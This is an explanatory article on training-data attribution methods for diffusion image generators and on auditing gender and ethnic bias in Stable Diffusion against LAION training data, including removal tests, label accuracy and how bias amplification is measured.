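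The test relies on seed consistency. When Serrà and colleagues removed up to 40 per cent of the training data at random and retrained the model, the same seeds still produced very similar pictures. A large change after a targeted removal therefore suggests that the removed images mattered, and random removal serves as the control.

Four standard measures of image similarity compare each picture with its regenerated version. For each measure, the researchers calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a picture regenerated after a method's removals has changed more than one regenerated after random removals. An AUC of 0.5 means the method did no better than chance, and 1 means its removals always had the larger effect.

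Liu and colleagues later repeated the test with the same design. The table gives the AUC from both papers, averaged over the four measures. DINO here means using the general-purpose image encoder of that name to choose the training images that look most like the generated picture. AbU (Attribution by Unlearning) is an earlier method that resembles MUCS.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO | CIFAR-10, repeat | ArtBench-10, repeat | MS-COCO, repeat |
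|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DINO | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| AbU | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 | – | – | – |

MUCS was clearly ahead of DAS on CIFAR-10 in both papers. On MS-COCO, the dataset most like the training data of a text-to-image generator, its lead shrank from 0.042 to 0.005. DINO, which doesn't use the diffusion model, scored close to both on that dataset.

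The AUC also depends on how much data the researchers remove. For one of Liu and colleagues' own methods on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.784 when they removed 1 per cent of the data for each picture to 0.938 when they removed 5 per cent. A high AUC does not mean that a picture disappears. In the original test, removing the images that MUCS selected lowered the average similarity by 16 to 18 per cent, compared with 13 to 14 per cent for DAS.

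None of the four measures captures gender, which is the main gap for an auditor. A regenerated image of a doctor could have the same pose, coat and background but a different face, and count as almost unchanged. Another could have a new background and count as very different, although both versions show a man. An auditor would have to count men and women separately.

### Unlearning the generated picture

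To find which training images contributed to a generated picture, MUCS makes the model unlearn that picture, then scores every training image by how much worse the model now handles it. GUDA instead makes the model unlearn a group of training images and checks how much worse it handles the generated picture. GUDA therefore needs one unlearned model per group, while MUCS needs one per generated picture.

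MUCS starts with a copy of the finished model and trains it to minimise

$$L_{\text{MUCS}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\ell(\hat x;\theta),\,\ell_{\text{null}}\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary diffusion loss, $\hat x$ is the generated picture and $\ell_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of an untrained model. The first term keeps the model good at denoising its training images. The second makes it worse at denoising the generated picture, but only until it is as bad as an untrained model. Training stops when the loss on the picture reaches 95 per cent of $\ell_{\text{null}}$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2, so preserving performance on the training data counts for more than forgetting the picture.

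The score of training image $x_i$ is the relative increase in its loss:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\ell_2(x_i)-\ell_1(x_i)}{|\ell_2(x_i)|+|\ell_1(x_i)|}\right]$$

where $\ell_1$ is the loss under the original model and $\ell_2$ the loss after unlearning. If one image's loss rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and another's from 0.50 to 0.52, the first scores about 0.09 and the second about 0.02. A plain subtraction would have given them the same score.

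The choice of noise matters even more. MUCS adds the same noise patterns to every training image, before and after unlearning. When Serrà and colleagues used separate random noise instead, the AUC on MS-COCO fell from 0.757 to about 0.61.

Attribution is meant to measure how removing a training image would affect the generated picture, but MUCS unlearns the picture and measures the effect on the training image. Influence functions give one reason to expect similar results. If the behaviour of interest is the loss on the generated picture, swapping the picture and the training image in the influence formula leaves the result unchanged, because the Hessian is symmetric. This argument holds only for small changes to the model, and MUCS makes a large one. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning the picture does not establish a causal relation, and the evidence for their method is the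 retraining test.

AbU uses the same idea, but its scores in that test were close to chance. It did much better in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), which tested a model trained on about 100,000 MS-COCO images. For one generated picture at a time, the researchers removed the 4,000 top-ranked training images and retrained the model. The loss on the picture rose by 0.0098 with AbU's ranking, 0.0096 with D-TRAK's and 0.0035 with random removal. However, D-TRAK did better than AbU when they compared the pixels of the regenerated pictures.

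The results could conflict because Serrà and colleagues wrote their own version of AbU and tuned it only on CIFAR-10, or because the two teams used different diffusion models. Serrà and colleagues' version also selected many of the same training images for unrelated pictures, with an average overlap of 26 to 40 per cent. A good result on one model does not guarantee that a method will work on another, so an auditor would need to run at least a small removal test on the model being audited.

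### Different methods blame different images

Serrà and colleagues also compared which training images different methods selected for the same generated artworks. Each selection held about 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, so two random selections would overlap by about 2 per cent. D-TRAK and DAS, which are closely related, shared 60.7 per cent. MUCS shared 36.0 per cent with D-TRAK and 32.5 per cent with DAS. The other 25 pairs of methods each overlapped by less than 30 per cent, and half of all 28 pairs overlapped by about 10 per cent or less.

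Poor methods account for some of this disagreement, but two-thirds of MUCS's and DAS's selections differed even though both methods did far better than chance on the same artworks. Both lists can contain influential images if the training set is redundant.

An auditor should therefore not treat the top of one list as the definitive causes. Suppose MUCS traces a picture of a male doctor mainly to one stock-photo agency and DAS traces it mainly to another. Retraining the generator without each agency's photographs, and then without both, would show whether one method is wrong or the agencies are interchangeable. The methods may also agree more about agencies than about single photographs, since different photographs can come from the same agency, but Serrà and colleagues measured only the overlap between individual images.

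Combining the methods' rankings gave mixed results. A weighted combination of seven methods raised the AUC from MUCS's 0.757 to 0.801 on MS-COCO and from 0.843 to 0.859 on ArtBench-10, but lowered it from 0.897 to 0.834 on CIFAR-10. The researchers set the weights according to how well each method did in the same test, so these figures may overstate the combination's performance. A combination of image and caption similarity alone, with no information from the diffusion model, reached 0.755 on MS-COCO.

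Liu and colleagues warn against judging the lists by eye. For a generated skateboarder, every method they compared put photographs of skateboarding at the top, including methods that did much worse in the removal test, so a plausible list is weak evidence that a method works well.

### What seed consistency means for an audit

Seed consistency makes an audit's before-and-after comparison more precise. Suppose an auditor generates 1,000 images of doctors from the same seeds with the original model and with a retrained one. In 30 cases a man becomes a woman, and in 20 cases a woman becomes a man. The share of women has risen by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If the auditor had used different seeds for each model, the margin would have been about 3.5 points, assuming about 20 per cent of the doctors were women.

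Random removal is also a useful control for retraining, as it is for unlearning. It leaves the mixture of images roughly as it was, so it should leave the share of women roughly the same. In Liu and colleagues' repeat, the random selections overlapped, so the control removed about 33 per cent of the data instead of the nominal 40. Similarity fell by only 2 to 3 per cent.

The result does not mean that the data are unimportant or that a developer could safely delete any third of them. The best attribution method changed the pictures much more than the control did, even though the attribution methods removed less of the data, between 21 and 32 per cent.

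### Pictures that depend on no single source

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, asked whether some generated pictures would stay the same no matter which single source was removed from the training data. Testing this by retraining would require a separate model for each source, so they used an ensemble of diffusion models instead. They trained each model on part of the data and averaged the models' noise predictions at every step. To remove a source, they switched off every model trained on it.

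With four models, for example, six sources can each be assigned to a different pair of models. If source A is in the training data of models 1 and 2, switching off those two models removes A completely. Source B, in models 1 and 3, is still represented by model 3. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so 22 models, with each source in 11 of them, could distinguish 705,432 sources.

This removes a source exactly, but it is not equivalent to retraining without that source. A source that was only in models 3 and 4 was in half of the original ensemble and is now in every remaining model. Other sources therefore gain or lose weight when A is removed, and the ensemble is also smaller. Dai and Gifford checked the method against retraining by removing whole classes of digits and clothes, and class frequencies changed in similar ways. For single images, they had only an indirect comparison.

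One group of researchers calls a picture unattributable if it stays the same whichever source they remove from the training data. To look for pictures that stayed exactly the same, they trained 20 models on handwritten digits whose pixels were either black or white. They divided the 59,984 training images at random into 190 sources. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (about 0.4 per cent) did not change by a single pixel under any of the 190 removals.

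Removing a source almost always changes pictures with continuous colours a little, so Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that any single removal caused. Across 23 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the largest change tended to be smaller when there were more training images. Extending the trend to 100 million images suggests that removing any one source would make no visible difference, though that dataset would be more than 600 times larger than any they used. But switching off half of an ensemble should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of removing a source, which makes the small changes more convincing.

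Visual resemblance was also a poor guide in the larger datasets. Some generated digits had a near-identical training image, but removing it made no perceptible difference. Other images were evidently enough to produce the same digit.

Dai and Gifford did not remove several sources at once, so an unattributable picture may still depend heavily on a group of them. Serrà and colleagues did change the pictures by removing hundreds or thousands of well-chosen images together, which suggests that such dependence is common. A bias audit of a web-scale model should therefore test large groups. All news and stock-photo sites together may have a large effect on how often the model draws women doctors, even if no single website has a measurable one.

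### Differences between training runs

Chance can mislead an audit. In an invented example, five training runs on all the data produce generators in which 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 per cent of the generated doctors are women. In five runs without one agency's data, the figures are 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 per cent. Both averages are 20 per cent, but an auditor who compared one run of each kind could find that removing the agency's data changes the share by anything from −9 to +9 percentage points.

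Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues propose several ways to compare such sets of results. If $X$ is the measurement with all the data and $Y$ the measurement without the group, three of them are

$$\mathbb{E}(X)-\mathbb{E}(Y), \qquad \text{Var}(Y)-\text{Var}(X), \qquad W_2(X,Y).$$

The difference in averages is zero here, but the difference in variance shows that the results have become less predictable, with the standard deviation rising from 0.6 to 5.7 points. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far the results as a whole have moved. For two sets of five numbers, it is the square root of the average squared difference between the numbers when both sets are sorted and paired in order. Here it is 5.1 points.

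An auditor should report at least the average and the spread, because a developer releases only one of the possible models.

To estimate these quantities without retraining for every removal, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues use unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through the whole of training. If $r_t$ is the effect on the parameters of giving example $k$ slightly less weight, then at each step

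$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_k^t\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ is the Hessian for the current batch of $B$ examples, and $\delta_k^t$ is 1 if the batch contains example $k$ and 0 otherwise. The first term carries the earlier effect forward, and the second adds to it each time example $k$ is in the batch. Repeating the calculation over several training runs gives a predicted distribution.

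Retraining small models without part of their data has supported the attribution method's predictions. For a network trained on data about concrete, the predicted results were closer to those of the retrained models than the original results were. On handwritten digits, the method found training images whose removal changed the variance a lot but the average only slightly, and retraining confirmed this. Neither test involved an image generator, and few auditors could train a large generator several times to run the same check.

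Attribution scores, including those from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, also change between runs. *f-INE* warns that data with little apparent influence in one run may matter in the next, so deleting it could be a mistake.

The results of the removal test also vary between runs. In Liu and colleagues' six runs on CIFAR-10, the standard error for DAS was 0.035, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 0.09. They also retrained each model with the same random seed as its original, to isolate the effect of the removed data. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it excludes some of the variation a developer would face when training a new model with a different seed.

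### Faster attribution and what it gives up

A bias audit may need scores for thousands of generated pictures, so the computing time per picture matters. On MS-COCO, MUCS takes about 57 minutes per picture on one graphics processor, or 39 days for 1,000 pictures. Other methods do most of their computation once, store the result and reuse it for every picture. The table compares the methods' computing demands on MS-COCO with their AUC from Liu and colleagues' test. TIDE is the small network that Liu and colleagues trained to reproduce the rankings of TID, their slower gradient-based method.

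| Method | Preparation | Time per picture | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | none | 57 minutes | 0.738 |
| DAS | 38 hours | under a second | 0.733 |
| TIDE | 10 hours | milliseconds | 0.748 |
| DINO | 37 seconds | under a second | 0.731 |

The differences in AUC are no larger than the margins of error, so the extra computation helped very little on this dataset. It helped a lot on CIFAR-10, where TIDE scored 0.858 and DINO 0.631. TID itself reached 0.783 on MS-COCO, but it has to reprocess the training set for each new batch of images, because storing the gradients it needs would take about a petabyte even for CIFAR-10.

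TIDE works only for the diffusion model and dataset on which Liu and colleagues trained it. An auditor who retrained the generator without an agency's images would have to train TIDE again before using it on the new model. TIDE also learns only to rank training images by influence, not to measure how large each image's influence is. Its teacher also discards this information by ignoring the lengths of the gradients, although the mathematical derivation requires them. Restoring those lengths lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.835 to 0.783.

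Wang and colleagues took a similar approach to a much larger dataset. Their teacher was AbU+, a version of AbU that approximates curvature better and took 2.28 hours per picture on MS-COCO. They used it to rank 10,000 similar training images for each of 5,000 generated pictures, then trained a small network on top of existing image and text encoders to place highly ranked images close to the generated picture. Attribution is then a nearest-neighbour search that takes 18.7 milliseconds.

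The fast version was less accurate than its teacher, AbU+. After removing the 4,000 top-scoring images and retraining, the loss on the generated picture rose by 0.0107 with AbU+, 0.0094 with the fast version and 0.0080 with the fast version's encoders before training. Removing random images raised it by 0.0035. The fast version thus kept about four-fifths of AbU+'s advantage over random removal, but its encoders already had more than three-fifths before training.

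Wang and colleagues found it impractical to retrain Stable Diffusion on the 400 million images of LAION-400M, so they checked only whether the fast version reproduced the rankings of AbU+. Close agreement would show that the fast version approximates AbU+ well, but not that either method had found the images that influenced the output. AbU+ was also too slow to rank all of LAION, so for each picture it ranked 100,000 candidates chosen by a similarity search. During training, the fast version also learned to rank images outside this set last. This procedure is likely to miss the cause of a skew if it lies in images that do not resemble the output.

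The rankings on LAION also depended strongly on captions. Encoders that used only the images performed much worse than those that included text, which suggests that AbU+ itself favoured training images with similar captions. This could be a problem for the prompt "a doctor", because photographs of men and women may have the same caption, such as "a doctor at work". Ranking by caption similarity would then turn up pictures of doctors without explaining why most of the generated doctors are men.

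Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking does not show how strong or concentrated the influence is. The ranking looks the same whether ten images account for most of a picture or a million images each contribute a little. An auditor needs to know which is true, because removing ten images would help only in the first case.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, score training images without using the model. They add noise to the generated picture, cut it into small overlapping patches, and compare each patch with every patch in the training images. Closer matches get more weight, following the formula for an ideal denoiser that works on patches. To score a training image, they add up the weights of its 100 best matches to each generated patch, sum these totals over the whole picture, and average over five noise levels.

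On generated celebrity faces, this method had an LDS of 13.9 per cent, compared with 16.8 for D-TRAK and 3.0 for CLIP similarity. LDS measures how well a method predicts the loss on single pictures. In a removal test on 60 pictures, removing the method's 1,000 top-ranked images changed the pixels more than removing D-TRAK's selection did, with a median distance of 14.4 against 13.2. Measured with CLIP, D-TRAK's removals changed the pictures slightly more. A method that compares pixels may have an advantage when the test also measures changes in pixels.

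An outsider who has the training images but not the model could use this method, though choosing its settings required retrained models. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a "principled guess" about how the data might have influenced a picture. They found the scores fairly consistent across different kinds of model, and suggest that part of the relationship between data and output does not depend on the model. But the method gives a picture the same attribution whichever model produced it, so if two generators trained on the same images drew women doctors at different rates, the method could not explain the difference.

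## Comparing the training set with the images generated

An auditor with access to both the training images and the generator can also compare the training images with generated ones, without retraining, unlearning or scoring individual images. The auditor measures a skew in the training data, such as the share of women in pictures whose captions mention doctors, and then measures the same share in generated images of doctors. Repeating this for many occupations shows whether the generated shares follow the training shares. Because the auditor doesn't change the training data, the comparison can show that the two skews are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

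Many studies of bias measure only the generated images. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2.3 million pictures from five models, but not the models' training data. Other studies compare the images with real-world statistics. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that 76.4 per cent of 8,000 pictures of people at work, from four generations of Stable Diffusion, showed men, and compared this with US workforce statistics. That is a reasonable test of how well a generator reflects society, but it doesn't show whether a bias came from the training data or from the model. If 20 per cent of real engineers were women but only 10 per cent of those in the training pictures, a generator that drew 10 per cent women would be reproducing its data accurately.

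### Labelling 200 million people

The comparison needs labels for the people in the training set, but web collections do not include them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides them for LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. An object detector drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels for such small pictures did not agree reliably with human ones. About 199.9 million boxes remained, in 107.5 million images.

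To label gender, the researchers had three AI models that can read images sort three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They chose 100,000 boxes, nearly all of them ones on which the three models agreed, and used most of these to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole collection. The classifier was right on 97.2 per cent of the held-back boxes, but these were mostly easy cases because the three models had agreed on them. On two other datasets, labelled by people, it scored 95 and 90 per cent.

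Race and ethnicity were harder to label. The researchers first searched the captions for country names and related words, such as "India" for South Asian. A box became a training example only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5 per cent of the candidates for "Black" and 2.7 per cent of those for "Latino", so the classifier learned from people who were unusually typical of each category as the models labelled it.

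Two people then labelled 648 of the boxes by hand. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the people, and 0.654 between the two people. If the eight possible labels were equally common, both figures would mean agreement on a little under 70 per cent of boxes. The classifier therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, which is not very well. For gender, the classifier and the people never confused men with women. They disagreed about which pictures were unclear or mixed, partly because the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

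All these labels describe how a person looks to others, and the gender labels cover only men and women. About 42 per cent of the boxes show men and 35 per cent show women. About 28 per cent show white people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. Race or ethnicity is unclear in more than half of the boxes.

### Who appears beside crime-related captions

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for links between groups of people and captions about crime. They found the images whose captions contained any of 63 words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest", and compared the people shown with those in the whole collection.

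| Group | Change in share beside crime-related words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A rise of 206 per cent roughly triples the group's share. If Middle Eastern people appeared in 2 per cent of the clearly labelled images overall, they would appear in about 6 per cent of those with crime-related captions.

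The people in these pictures may not be the criminals. A caption with "arrest" may describe a police officer, and "battery", which is also on the list, can mean a phone battery. The labels could also strengthen the link between "Middle Eastern" and crime. The classifier learned that label partly from pictures whose captions name countries in the region, and many of these may be news photographs. It might then apply the label more readily to other news photographs, whose captions mention crime more often than most.

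A generator trained on such captions could plausibly learn to draw criminals as Middle Eastern or Black men, but the researchers did not test this with generated pictures. They did check 59 crime words in CLIP, the image and text encoder. All but "felony" were associated more with men than with women in both the captions and CLIP, but the strength of a word's association in the captions poorly predicted its strength in CLIP.

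### Predicting the generated share from the training share

Girrbach and colleagues' test on generated pictures concerned gender. They took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two published lists and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions. This left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from the other. For each word, they took the matching images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

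They then asked Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for "A picture of a sailor" and so on, until they had 100 pictures per word that each showed one person of recognisable gender, or had made 500 attempts. Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts the generated share $g_c$ for word $c$ from the training share $t_c$, and calculated how well it fits:

$$\hat g_c = a + b\,t_c, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (g_c - \hat g_c)^2}{\sum_c (g_c - \bar g)^2}$$

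where $\bar g$ is the average generated share. $R^2$ is the proportion of the variation between words that the line accounts for. It was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, and the correlation was 0.80 for both. Words that appear beside women in the training captions therefore tend to produce women, across a far wider range of words than the few dozen occupations that most studies use.

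The prediction is still rough for any single word. If the generated shares had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an $R^2$ of 0.64 would leave a typical error of 18 points. An auditor who knew that 40 per cent of LAION's doctors were women could not confidently say whether women would make up 20 or 50 per cent of the doctors generated. Sampling error explains little of this, since a share measured on 100 pictures has a standard error of at most 5 points.

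Fitting curves instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points. The researchers think the true relation is S-shaped, with generated shares closer to 0 or 100 per cent than the training shares. But an S-shaped curve cannot explain why many words that appear mostly beside women in the data still produced mostly images of men.

The same test for race and ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough beside people who were not white. The figure of about 64 per cent therefore applies only to gender.

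LAION-400M is also only a stand-in for the data used to train the models. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, that version was trained first on laion2B-en, the English part of the larger LAION-5B, and then on 170 million of LAION-5B's high-resolution images. CompVis, the group that published the model, lists further training for the later versions, including on a subset called "laion-improved-aesthetics". Girrbach and colleagues expect LAION-400M to have a similar mix of concepts to the training data, and they found a similar mix of people in another web collection, CC12M. However, *Data Matters Most*, an audit of CLIP models, found that going from LAION's 400 million images to 2 billion increased the models' skew, so the two collections may not be interchangeable. Using a stand-in would usually weaken a correlation, so the one with the actual training data may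 be stronger than 0.80.

### What R² leaves out

$R^2$ measures how closely the points lie along a line, regardless of which line it is. The invented figures below give the share of women in images of three jobs, in a training set and in the output of three generators.

| | Job A | Job B | Job C | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 50% | 60% | – |
| Generator 1 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 1 |
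| Generator 2 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 1 |
| Generator 3 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 1 |

The first generator doubles every job's distance from an equal split. The second lowers the share of women by 30 percentage points for every job, and the third reverses the stereotypes. A straight line predicts each generator's output perfectly. The correlation of +0.80 rules out a general reversal in Stable Diffusion, but neither number shows whether the model copies the skew in its data, doubles it or adds a general preference for men. An auditor needs the slope $b$ and the intercept $a$, or a direct comparison of the shares, to find out.

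Girrbach and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that co-occurrences in the data "linearly explained" 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They use "explained" in its statistical sense, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that the training data cause 64 per cent of the bias and the model causes the rest. The earlier text's "predicts" is less likely to mislead.

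Another cause could produce much of the same correlation. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with the text encoder from CLIP, whose developers have not released its training data. If that encoder associates "nurse" with women and "mechanic" with men, the generator may draw them accordingly, and the gender shares in its images would match LAION's because CLIP's training data and LAION come from the same society. Retraining the generator on rebalanced images while keeping the text encoder fixed would help separate the encoder's influence from LAION's. Girrbach and colleagues suggest experiments with rebalanced data for race and ethnicity, where their results were weakest.

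$R^2$ also depends on which words are in the test. It tends to be lower for words that all lean the same way than for a list that runs from mechanics to nurses, because there is less variation to account for. This may partly explain the poor fit on crime words, although the researchers attribute it to the small number of words.

### Captions describe people that prompts leave open

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked directly whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the skew in its data. They searched the captions of LAION-5B for 62 occupations and took 500 training images for each. They then generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, none of which mentioned gender. For the share of women among the generated images, $G$, and among the training images, $T$, both in per cent, their measure of bias amplification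 is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

Amplification is positive when the generated images are further from an equal split than the training images. Averaged over occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the skew by 12.57 percentage points.

But the training captions often indicate gender, while a prompt such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic" does not. On average, 59.5 per cent of the captions contained a gendered word, a pronoun or a recognisable first name. Writers also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68 per cent of those showing women had such a clue in the caption, compared with 30 per cent of those showing men. The pictures whose captions are most like the prompt therefore include a larger share of men than the training pictures of mechanics as a whole.

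Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were closer to the prompts. In one version they left out every caption with a gender clue. In another they used a language model to pick the 500 captions most similar to each prompt, which also helped with words that have several meanings. For example, a random caption with "president" may be about the head of a business association, but the image generator usually draws a head of state, and most of the training images with the most similar captions show one too. The table shows the average amplification in percentage points.

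| Training images compared | "Face of" | "Portrait photo" | "Smiling" | "At work" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender clues | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Captions most like the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
| Most like the prompt, without gender clues | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

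Matching the captions removes about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. What remains is small enough to be due to chance for the "face of" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the other two, including "portrait photo", which keeps about half of its original amplification. Results for version 1.5 were similar, with average amplification falling from 12.07 to 3.59.

The researchers also removed the mismatch by using the training captions themselves as prompts. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Much of this is unsurprising, because the generated gender matched the training picture for 98.41 per cent of captions with gender clues. Captions without such clues are a better test, and for those amplification was 2.05 points. Given the same text, the model comes close to reproducing the proportions in its data, as expected of a model trained to predict the average over the images that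 fit a caption.

The averages leave out some of the largest shifts. Seshadri and colleagues excluded any occupation with mostly women in the training data and mostly men in the output, or the reverse. Women make up 65.2 per cent of supervisors in the training images, for example, but only 4.8 to 18.3 per cent in the generated ones, depending on the prompt. Gendered captions cannot easily explain this. If most supervisors in the data are women, one would expect captions to specify gender mainly for the men, and dropping those captions should raise the training share of women further. The excluded occupations may also differ from row to row, since choosing other captions can move an occupation's training share across 50 per cent, so part of the fall from 12.57 to 4.35 could come from averaging over a different set of jobs.

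These results may help explain the S-shape that Girrbach and colleagues suspect. They counted every caption that contained a word, including those that mention gender. If writers mention gender mostly when it is unexpected, such captions bring the training shares closer to an even split and make the generated shares look extreme by comparison.

### The engineer

Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the effect with engineers. About 25 per cent of the training pictures show women, but only 10 per cent of the generated ones do. The apparent amplification is

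$$|10 - 50| - |25 - 50| = 40 - 25 = 15 \text{ points}.$$

Women appear in 40 per cent of the training pictures whose captions contain gender clues, compared with 10 per cent of those whose captions don't. The overall figure of 25 per cent is halfway between, so about half of the captions must contain a clue. Of 500 training pictures, that makes 250 with clues, 100 of them showing women, and 250 without, 25 of them showing women. The prompt contains no gender clue, so it belongs with the second group. Compared with those pictures, amplification is $|10-50| - |10-50| = 0$.

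The example simplifies the study's detailed results, in which women make up 20.6 per cent of the engineers in the training images and between 0 and 2.6 per cent of those that version 1.4 generates. The "face of" prompt produces the 2.6 per cent, which gives an amplification of 18 points when compared with all the captions. If the figure for captions without gender clues is 10 per cent, the amplification compared with those would still be 7.4 points. Engineers may therefore be one of the occupations for which the model exaggerates the training set's gender imbalance.

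The simple comparison is still used. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, gives the drop from 25 to 10 per cent as its example of amplification. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which studies how bias changes with generation settings, is more cautious and does not estimate a baseline for lawyers in LAION-5B, because captions and prompts differ.

Small changes to the prompt also affect how often the model generates women. Women appear in 40.8 per cent of the training pictures of doctors. Version 1.4 generated women in 33.7 per cent of its pictures for the prompt "the face of a doctor", 3.8 per cent for "a portrait photo of a doctor" and 57.6 per cent for "a photo of a doctor at work". An auditor who tested only one of these prompts could report that the model almost never shows doctors as women, or that it does so slightly more than half the time.

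### Errors in the gender labels

Both studies count men and women automatically, so labelling errors can look like amplification. Seshadri and colleagues used a face detector to drop pictures without a single face, then used CLIP to classify gender and discarded every picture classified with less than 90 per cent confidence. In their check on 200 images, CLIP's label matched the majority human judgement 98 per cent of the time.

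Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, tested this procedure and six others on 6,000 generated pictures they had labelled by hand. It was again about 98 per cent accurate on the pictures it kept, but it discarded 80.9 per cent of the pictures in which people could clearly see the person's gender. The bias score was the difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by their sum and averaged over prompts. The procedure overstated this score by about 9 per cent for two of the three generators and 27 per cent for the third, so the least biased generator looked more biased than one of the others.

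A filter can distort the measured share of men or women even if every label it assigns is right. Suppose 60 of 100 generated doctors are men and 40 are women, and the filter keeps 30 of the men but 10 of the women, perhaps because more of the women wear surgical masks. The measured share of women is then 25 per cent instead of 40. If the filter treats training photographs differently from generated pictures, the difference will look like amplification or hide real amplification.

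The problem was probably smaller in Seshadri and colleagues' own experiment, at least for portraits. Their percentages for the portrait prompt are mostly multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 usable pictures per occupation. With the "at work" prompt, the percentages for some occupations, such as attorneys (65.1 per cent) and accountants (35.7 per cent), are not multiples of 0.2, so the filter must have removed some of those pictures.

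Without a filter, CLIP makes a different error, because it assigns a gender even to pictures without a person. In Lyu and colleagues' test, this understated the bias by 4 to 9 per cent. CLIP was also right more often about men (97.5 per cent) than about women (90.2 per cent). At those rates, a true share of 40 per cent women would appear as about 38 per cent, and 2 per cent as about 4. The combination that worked best used one program to find faces and another to exclude pictures with several prominent people, and left only the judgement of gender to CLIP. Its bias scores were within about 1.2 per cent of the hand-labelled ones.

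Girrbach and colleagues used different labelling models for the training images and the generated ones, so a difference between the labellers could shift the line they fitted. Errors that both models share are harder to notice. If both take a nurse's uniform as a sign that the wearer is a woman, they will overcount women among nurses in both sets, and the correlation will look stronger than it is. An auditor could estimate both kinds of error by hand-labelling a few hundred pictures from each set with the same instructions.

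### Which training images to blame

An auditor might want to know why a generator draws so few women when a short prompt asks for an engineer without mentioning gender. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that comparing its output with every training image that has "engineer" in the caption is too broad. The images whose captions are also short and don't mention gender are probably more important.

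The example of the 500 engineers shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose a developer deletes the 100 pictures of women whose captions reveal their gender. The share of women among all the engineers falls from 25 per cent to about 6, but among the pictures without gender clues in their captions it stays at 10. If the model learned its response to "an engineer" from the pictures without clues, its output will hardly change. If the developer instead keeps every picture and deletes the gender clues from the captions, all 500 captions will resemble the prompt. Since 25 per cent of those pictures show women, the generated share could rise from 10 towards 25 per cent.

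Neither study retrained a model to test this. A real network shares what it learns between similar captions, so the effects would probably be less clear-cut than in the example. Still, the example suggests that changing captions could help, which attribution by image source would miss. If a stock-photo agency supplies most of the pictures of women engineers and captions them all "female engineer", removing them may have little effect on what the neutral prompt produces. The auditor would conclude that the agency hardly matters, although its pictures could help a good deal if they were captioned differently. Seshadri and colleagues recommend rewriting training captions to look more like the prompts people use, which they think may reduce amplification.

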